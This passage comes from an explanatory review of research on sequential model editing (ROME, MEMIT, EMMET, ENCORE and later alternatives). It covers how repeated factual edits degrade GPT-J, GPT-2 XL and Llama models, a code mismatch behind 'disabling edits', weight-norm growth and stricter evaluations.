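- **General ability.** They gave the model four ordinary language tasks, with 200 examples each: judging whether a review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same, whether one statement follows from another, and whether a sentence is grammatical.
- **Change in the weights.** They calculated the distance between the edited layer and its original version.

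With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded at first, but the model became steadily less accurate on related facts, gradually lost earlier edits, and scored lower on the language tasks. The researchers call this phase gradual forgetting. Then, between about 100 and 1,000 edits, the model collapsed. It lost nearly all the earlier edits, its score on the language tasks fell to zero, and new edits began to fail. After the collapse, GPT-J continued a sentence about *The Tonight Show* almost entirely by repeating "CBS" dozens of times. The researchers call this phase catastrophic forgetting, an established term for a network abruptly losing old abilities when it learns something new.

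| Method | New edits | Earlier edits | Language tasks | Sudden collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Almost all succeed | Only a handful survive at any time | Gradual decline | None seen |
| MEND | Fail within 100 edits | All lost within 100 edits | Zero within 100 edits | Fails almost from the start |
| ROME | Almost all succeed until the collapse | Gradual loss, then nearly all | Gradual decline, then zero | After about 100 to 1,000 edits |
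| MEMIT | Most succeed until the collapse | About a third of ROME's losses | Steady on GPT-J, gradual decline on GPT-2 XL, then zero | After about 1,400 edits on GPT-J and 4,000 on GPT-2 XL |

MEMIT was clearly better than ROME on everything except the success of new edits. It still damaged the smaller model, GPT-2 XL, which could no longer tell whether two sentences meant the same thing well before it collapsed. Fine-tuning never caused a collapse, but it seems of little use because it keeps only the last few corrections.

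### Why the models collapsed

Gupta and colleagues explain both phases by drift in the weights. The layers of a model are trained together, and each depends on the others' usual output. Repeated editing moves one layer further from its original state while the rest stay the same, until the other layers can no longer use its output. The measurements broadly fit this explanation, since the distance from the original weights grew as the edits went on and jumped at the moment of collapse.

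But for ROME, the researchers' follow-up points to a different cause of the collapse. When they took each fact whose edit had collapsed a model and made it the first edit to a fresh copy, the copy broke immediately. These "disabling edits" moved the layer by 3.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> on average, compared with 8.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for a normal edit. The difference is a factor of about 400, although the paper describes it as three orders of magnitude.

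So editing a single bad fact with ROME was enough to break a model, and a long sequence of edits mainly made it more likely that such a fact would come up. This would also explain why the collapse came after 100 edits in one sample and 1,000 in another. If slow drift were responsible, the four samples should have collapsed after more similar numbers of edits. Gupta and Anumanchipalli later traced the disabling edits to a flaw in how ROME had been implemented.

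With MEMIT, by contrast, two findings suggest that the damage did build up. The edit that finally broke the model did no such harm when it was made first, and the collapse came at a fairly consistent point across the samples. The researchers suspect that spreading each change over several layers protected the model from any single edit, though they did not test this directly.

### Why earlier tests had missed the problem

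Most earlier studies made one edit, tested the result and started again with the original model. They could not have seen gradual forgetting, because there were no earlier edits to lose and the damage from one normal edit is tiny. But the MEMIT paper had already reported that all methods got worse when edits followed one another, in some cases after as few as ten.

Disabling edits are harder to excuse, since a single one breaks a model. But they are rare, and they count as successes by the usual measure, because the model gives the new fact a higher probability than the old one. A few ruined models among hundreds or thousands of good ones would hardly change an average. The damage shows up clearly on ordinary language tasks, but according to Gupta and colleagues, no earlier study of editing had directly measured performance on those tasks. Gu and colleagues independently proposed the same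 kind of check at about the same time.

The study has limits. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, and both are tiny by 2026 standards. The researchers acknowledged in 2024 that larger models might respond differently. Both are also base models, which only continue text and were not trained as assistants. The edits were all deliberately false, so they contradicted what the models had learned, and adding new, true facts might do less harm. The team also inserted facts one at a time even with MEMIT, which was designed to take them in batches, so the figure of 1,400 edits may understate what it could do in normal use.

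## Repairs to model editing and how well they hold

Gupta and Anumanchipalli followed the forgetting study with four papers on ROME, MEMIT and related methods. With various co-authors, they fixed a fault in ROME's code, tested whether a stricter method related to MEMIT would do less damage, tried to slow the remaining decay, and cut the preparation time.

### A mismatch in ROME's code

The disabling edits, single-fact edits that broke a model immediately, happened because the code released by Meng's group did not match ROME's published formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the mismatch after first looking for a cause in ROME's mathematics and finding none.

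The formula uses one key throughout. This is *k*<sub>\*</sub>, the average over many versions of the prompt with random text in front. The code used this average in some places and the key for the bare prompt, *k*<sub>o</sub>, in others:

$$\hat{W}=W+\frac{v_*-Wk_o}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_o}\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

The formula uses the bare key in the gap between the wanted value and the current one and in the second half of the denominator, and it uses the average key everywhere else. The denominator therefore measures how much the two keys overlap. If the keys are nearly at right angles, the denominator is close to zero, and dividing by it makes the change to the weights very large.

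A small example shows the effect. Suppose each key has two numbers, *C* is the identity matrix (so it drops out), *W* is all zeros, and the value to insert is (2, 1). Let the average key be (1, 0). If the code uses it throughout, the denominator is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Now let the bare key be (0.05, 1). With the mismatch, the denominator is 1 × 0.05 + 0 × 1 = 0.05, and the change is twenty times larger:

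$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\begin{pmatrix}40&0\\20&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The bare prompt still produces the right value, since the larger matrix times (0.05, 1) is (2, 1). This helps explain why a disabling edit could count as a success under the usual measure. But the faulty edit changes the outputs for other subjects much more than the correct one does. For an unrelated key of (0.1, 1), the correct edit shifts the output by only (0.2, 0.1), while the faulty one shifts it by (4, 2), twice the value the edit was supposed to insert.

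Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences independently found the same fault, which they report in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary facts and 0.04 for those that broke the model. They also worked out why so few facts were affected. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all the harmful edits had a subject that was a single token at the start of the prompt. These models represent the first token quite differently from later ones, perhaps partly because it has no earlier text to draw on. Adding random text before the prompt moves the subject out of first place, so the average key ends up far from the bare key. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral put a special token at the start of every input, which protects them. When the researchers removed that token, these models collapsed too.

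The Berkeley team's repair, r-ROME, uses the average key everywhere. They also tried p-ROME, which uses the bare key everywhere. With each version, they made 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits to GPT-J. All scores are percentages, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns.

| Version | New fact more probable than old | Same, with the prompt reworded | Related facts unchanged | Overall score |
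|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

A model that had lost all its knowledge would probably score around 50 in each column, so the original version had little knowledge left. r-ROME is a large improvement, and the sudden collapses stopped. But its score for related facts was still below the 80.6 it reached when the researchers made each edit to a fresh copy of the model, so the gradual damage continued. Gupta and colleagues write that r-ROME allows long runs of edits "without loss of performance", but they contradict this in their limitations section, where they acknowledge that performance on ordinary language tasks still declines at scale.

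The repair also stops the disabling edits from harming the model, but most of them still fail. When Yang and colleagues applied the same correction to the facts that had caused collapse, the edit succeeded in only 5% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J. The test prompts again put the subject first, where its key no longer resembles the average key. Adding random text before the prompt raised both figures to 100%, but an ordinary user would have no reason to do that.

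### One aim under two constraints

With the sudden collapses explained, the gradual damage remained. One possible cause was that MEMIT inserts facts only approximately. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli show that ROME and MEMIT both try to leave a model's existing outputs alone while making it produce the new ones. They call these two goals preservation and memorisation. ROME treats memorisation as a strict condition:

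$$\min_{\hat{W}}\ \|\hat{W}K-WK\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{W}k_*=v_*$$

MEMIT turns it into a second quantity to minimise:

$$\min_{\hat{W}}\ \lambda\,\|\hat{W}K-WK\|^2+\|\hat{W}K_E-V_E\|^2$$

The columns of *K* are the keys to preserve, and *K<sub>E</sub>* and *V<sub>E</sub>* hold the keys and values of all the new facts. λ sets how much weight preservation gets, so MEMIT can store a new value slightly inexactly if an exact match would disturb too much else.

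MEMIT spreads changes over several layers, which had obscured its similarity to ROME. When the team restricted both methods to one layer and one fact at a time, using the repaired ROME, each scored 92.3 on GPT-J. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 89.6 and MEMIT 89.5.

The researchers then derived a version of ROME's strict condition for many facts at once, which they called EMMET. Its change to the weights is

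$$\Delta=(V_E-WK_E)\,(K_E^{T}C^{-1}K_E)^{-1}K_E^{T}C^{-1}$$

With a single fact, this reduces to ROME's formula. EMMET handled batches of up to 10,000 facts about as well as MEMIT did.

After batches of 256 edits to Llama 2 7B, both methods had harmed performance on four language tasks to a similar degree. The team had hoped EMMET would do less damage, because exact edits might disturb other knowledge less than approximate ones. They suspect that exactness doesn't help here because the key is an average over many prompts and only approximates the fact. This is plausible, but the edits they tested were not quite exact, because one of the matrices EMMET has to invert was numerically unstable and they added a small constant to its diagonal.

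### Early stopping and a limit on the norm

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) give the group's fullest account of the gradual damage in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*. They attribute the damage to searching too long for each new value and to the continual growth of the edited matrices. The February 2025 version had the bolder title *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, but in the version published in November, they wrote that the remedies "substantially mitigate" the degradation.

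The search for a new value keeps raising the probability of the new fact long after it has become the model's top answer. According to the February version, an unedited Llama 3 8B assigns an average probability of 49% to facts it learned in training. Edited facts reached 77% with MEMIT and 99% with EMMET. The researchers instead stop the search as soon as the new fact is the most probable continuation for every version of the prompt. This lowered the MEMIT figure to 41% and cut the time per edit from 8.7 seconds to 3.3.

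The growth is in the norm of each edited matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Over 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT increased the norm to more than ten times its original value. AlphaEdit, a 2024 method from another group that tries to confine each change to directions that do not affect preserved knowledge, doubled it. A model adds the outputs of all its layers together, so layers with larger outputs have more influence on the result. After the MEMIT edits, the five edited layers accounted for 85% of the total size of these outputs. The researchers call this "importance hacking". It helps the edits succeed by letting them override the rest of the model, which other tasks depend on.

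To limit the growth, they added a third term to MEMIT's objective, which penalises the squared distance between the old and new matrices. The problem still has an exact solution, so the edits stay fast. The February version calls the combination of both remedies ENCORE. The team tested it with 10,000 CounterFact edits in 100 successive batches of 100, so the model went through 100 rounds of changes and not 10,000. These are the overall scores at the end:

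| Method | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 74.2 | 67.9 | 50.1 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 73.7 | 73.9 | 57.2 |
| MEMIT with the norm limit | 74.5 | 74.9 | 71.9 |
| Both (ENCORE) | 74.6 | 76.0 | 73.7 |

On Llama 3, a method that had failed completely worked once the remedies were added, and most of the gain came from the norm limit. On GPT-2 XL, the remedies barely changed the score. EMMET with early stopping alone scored slightly higher than ENCORE on both Llama models, at 77.4 and 74.4. The main argument for the norm limit is therefore that it preserves the model's other abilities. Gupta and colleagues report no noticeable loss on six language tasks after all 10,000 edits with ENCORE.

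### Is the norm limit enough?

Later work supports the diagnosis but questions this kind of remedy. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, studied how the norm changes from one edit to the next. In the simplest case, where *C* is the identity matrix, the effect of edit number *n* is

$$\|W_n\|^2-\|W_{n-1}\|^2=\frac{\|v_*\|^2-\|W_{n-1}k_*\|^2}{\|k_*\|^2}$$

The matrix grows whenever the new value vector, *v*<sub>\*</sub>, is longer than the one it replaces, *W*<sub>n−1</sub>*k*<sub>\*</sub>. The researchers found that larger matrices also lead to longer new values, so the growth compounds and becomes roughly exponential. They argue that limiting the size of each step can fail to stop this feedback. ENCORE seems to use this kind of limit, since its formula penalises distance from the weights at the start of each batch. Liu and his co-authors left ENCORE out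 of their main comparison because they had no official settings for their models, which included Llama 3 8B.

Their own remedy is to rescale each new value to the typical length in the unedited model before inserting it. They then edited Llama 3 8B one fact at a time and counted it as collapsed when its overall score fell to 60. With AlphaEdit alone, the model collapsed after about 4,000 edits, but with rescaling it lasted through all 20,877. Rescaling helped MEMIT much less, delaying collapse from 400 edits to 1,500.

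Neither remedy protects related facts well. In Liu and colleagues' main test, Llama 3's score on such facts fell from 89.8 before editing to 60.4 after it. ENCORE scored 60.1 after 10,000 edits. Reasoning from the new facts was also weak. After 3,000 edits with rescaling, accuracy on questions that require combining several facts was 17%, though with AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME it had fallen to about zero.

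Two 2025 papers offer other explanations for the decay. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* links it to how evenly the weights of different neurons spread out in direction. Failures coincided with large swings in this measure, but that alone doesn't establish that the swings caused them. *EvoEdit* focuses on new edits interfering with old ones. After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, accuracy on the first 100 had dropped by 53%, compared with 2% for a version that updates its list of protected directions as it goes.

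### Less preparation

The group's other 2025 paper, *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, is about the computation MEMIT requires before it can edit a model. MEMIT needs an estimate of the key matrix *C*, which Meng's group made by collecting about 44 million key vectors from Wikipedia text for each layer they planned to edit. Gupta, Lu and colleagues report that this takes 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 for Llama 2 7B on a single graphics processor.

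Most of that work proved unnecessary. The formula needs an invertible matrix, which requires roughly as many independent key vectors as each key has entries (6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J). Using the bare minimum gave poor results; in single edits to GPT-2 XL, it lowered EMMET's overall score from 83.6 to 49.9. But twice the minimum was enough to match the full procedure on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Llama 2 needed about ten times the minimum, which is only 0.25% of the original 44 million. At these sample sizes, the preparation takes minutes at most.

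The researchers tested single edits and single batches, and left long runs of edits and ordinary language tasks for later. A rough estimate of *C* seems most likely to cause trouble in those untested cases, because the method uses *C* to determine which existing outputs to protect.

### Tests closer to real use

Nearly all these scores use the forgetting study's lenient standard, which only compares the probabilities of the new and old facts. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models could answer questions. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering sets, picked those a model got wrong, and edited in the right answers. The model then wrote its own reply after a normal instruction, and another language model judged the reply.

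They compared this with a common way of testing edits, which is easier to pass. It feeds the model the correct answer word by word, so an early mistake cannot cause later ones. It also cuts the reply off at the length of the correct answer, which hides any failure after that point. In one example, an edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics but then kept repeating his name.

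For single edits to Llama 3 8B, the repaired ROME scored 98.7% on the forgiving test and 69.1% on the realistic one. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, it scored 0.1% on the realistic test for each of the three models tested (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B). Stricter scoring explains only part of this result, since the method scored only 3% to 11% even on the forgiving test.

That is far below the 97.9% that r-ROME achieved on GPT-J after 5,000 edits, though the two tests used different facts, scoring and models. In a footnote to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, the Berkeley researchers had themselves written that GPT-J was easier to edit than other models and not the best one for judging success. The new results suggest that they were right, and that r-ROME's score on GPT-J is little evidence of how well it would work in practice.

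MEMIT did no better when editing one fact at a time. Editing all 1,000 facts in a single batch helped, but no method that Yang and colleagues tested in batches reached 30%. They did not test ENCORE, which first appeared in the same month, so it is unclear how much of its improvement would remain on realistic questions. The Berkeley group does not appear to have published a reply, and its latest paper on editing appears to be the one from November 2025.

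Narrower tests from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* measures how well edited models follow instructions. Its own method scored 67.3% on Llama 3.1 8B after 20 successive edits and 59.2% after 40, far fewer edits than the thousands made in other studies. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* tests whether ROME edits made in one language carry over to others. For English edits to Gemma 3 4B, the model's shift towards the new answer was 2.58 in English, 0.64 in German, 0.25 in Hindi and about 0.03 in Chinese. A correction made in English may therefore leave the old answer in place for many users who ask in other languages.

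### Doing without ROME and MEMIT

Some researchers think ordinary fine-tuning would work better, though Gupta and Anumanchipalli's forgetting study found that it kept only the last few corrections. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that editing researchers had misused fine-tuning by training on each fact until the model learned it and never returning to it, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Normal training goes through the whole set repeatedly. Switching to repeated passes alone raised one fine-tuning method's success on 1,000 facts from 75% to nearly 100% on Llama 3 8B, and from 41% to 100% on Mistral 7B. Training on several facts at a time also reduced the harm to general abilities.

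Yang and his co-authors report making 100,000 edits, and editing models of up to 72 billion weights, without loss of general ability. But their method revisits old edits, which ROME never does. To add one fact immediately, they would add it to the collection of edits and fine-tune on the whole collection again. This is practical, since a list of corrections takes little storage, but it avoids the problem that the Berkeley repairs were meant to solve. They also found that training almost any part of any layer could insert the facts, which weakens the case for editing only the middle layers, where Meng's group had located them.

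Other repairs leave the model's original weights unchanged and store the corrections separately. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) attach a memory to one layer, and the memory supplies a stored correction when the input resembles one of its keys. They report an overall score above 0.93 after 50,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) also puts new facts in a memory and tests it with 5,000 edits in batches of 100. The method in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the model the new fact as text along with the question and makes the outdated answer less likely.

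Storing edits separately avoids the growth in the weights, but it does not guarantee useful answers. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, GRACE, an earlier memory method, left unrelated answers completely intact but gave the corrected answer only about 2% of the time.

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from small models. The Berkeley group has tested nothing larger than Llama 3 8B, which it also studied in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024). Most of its critics and rivals use models of similar size, such as Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.
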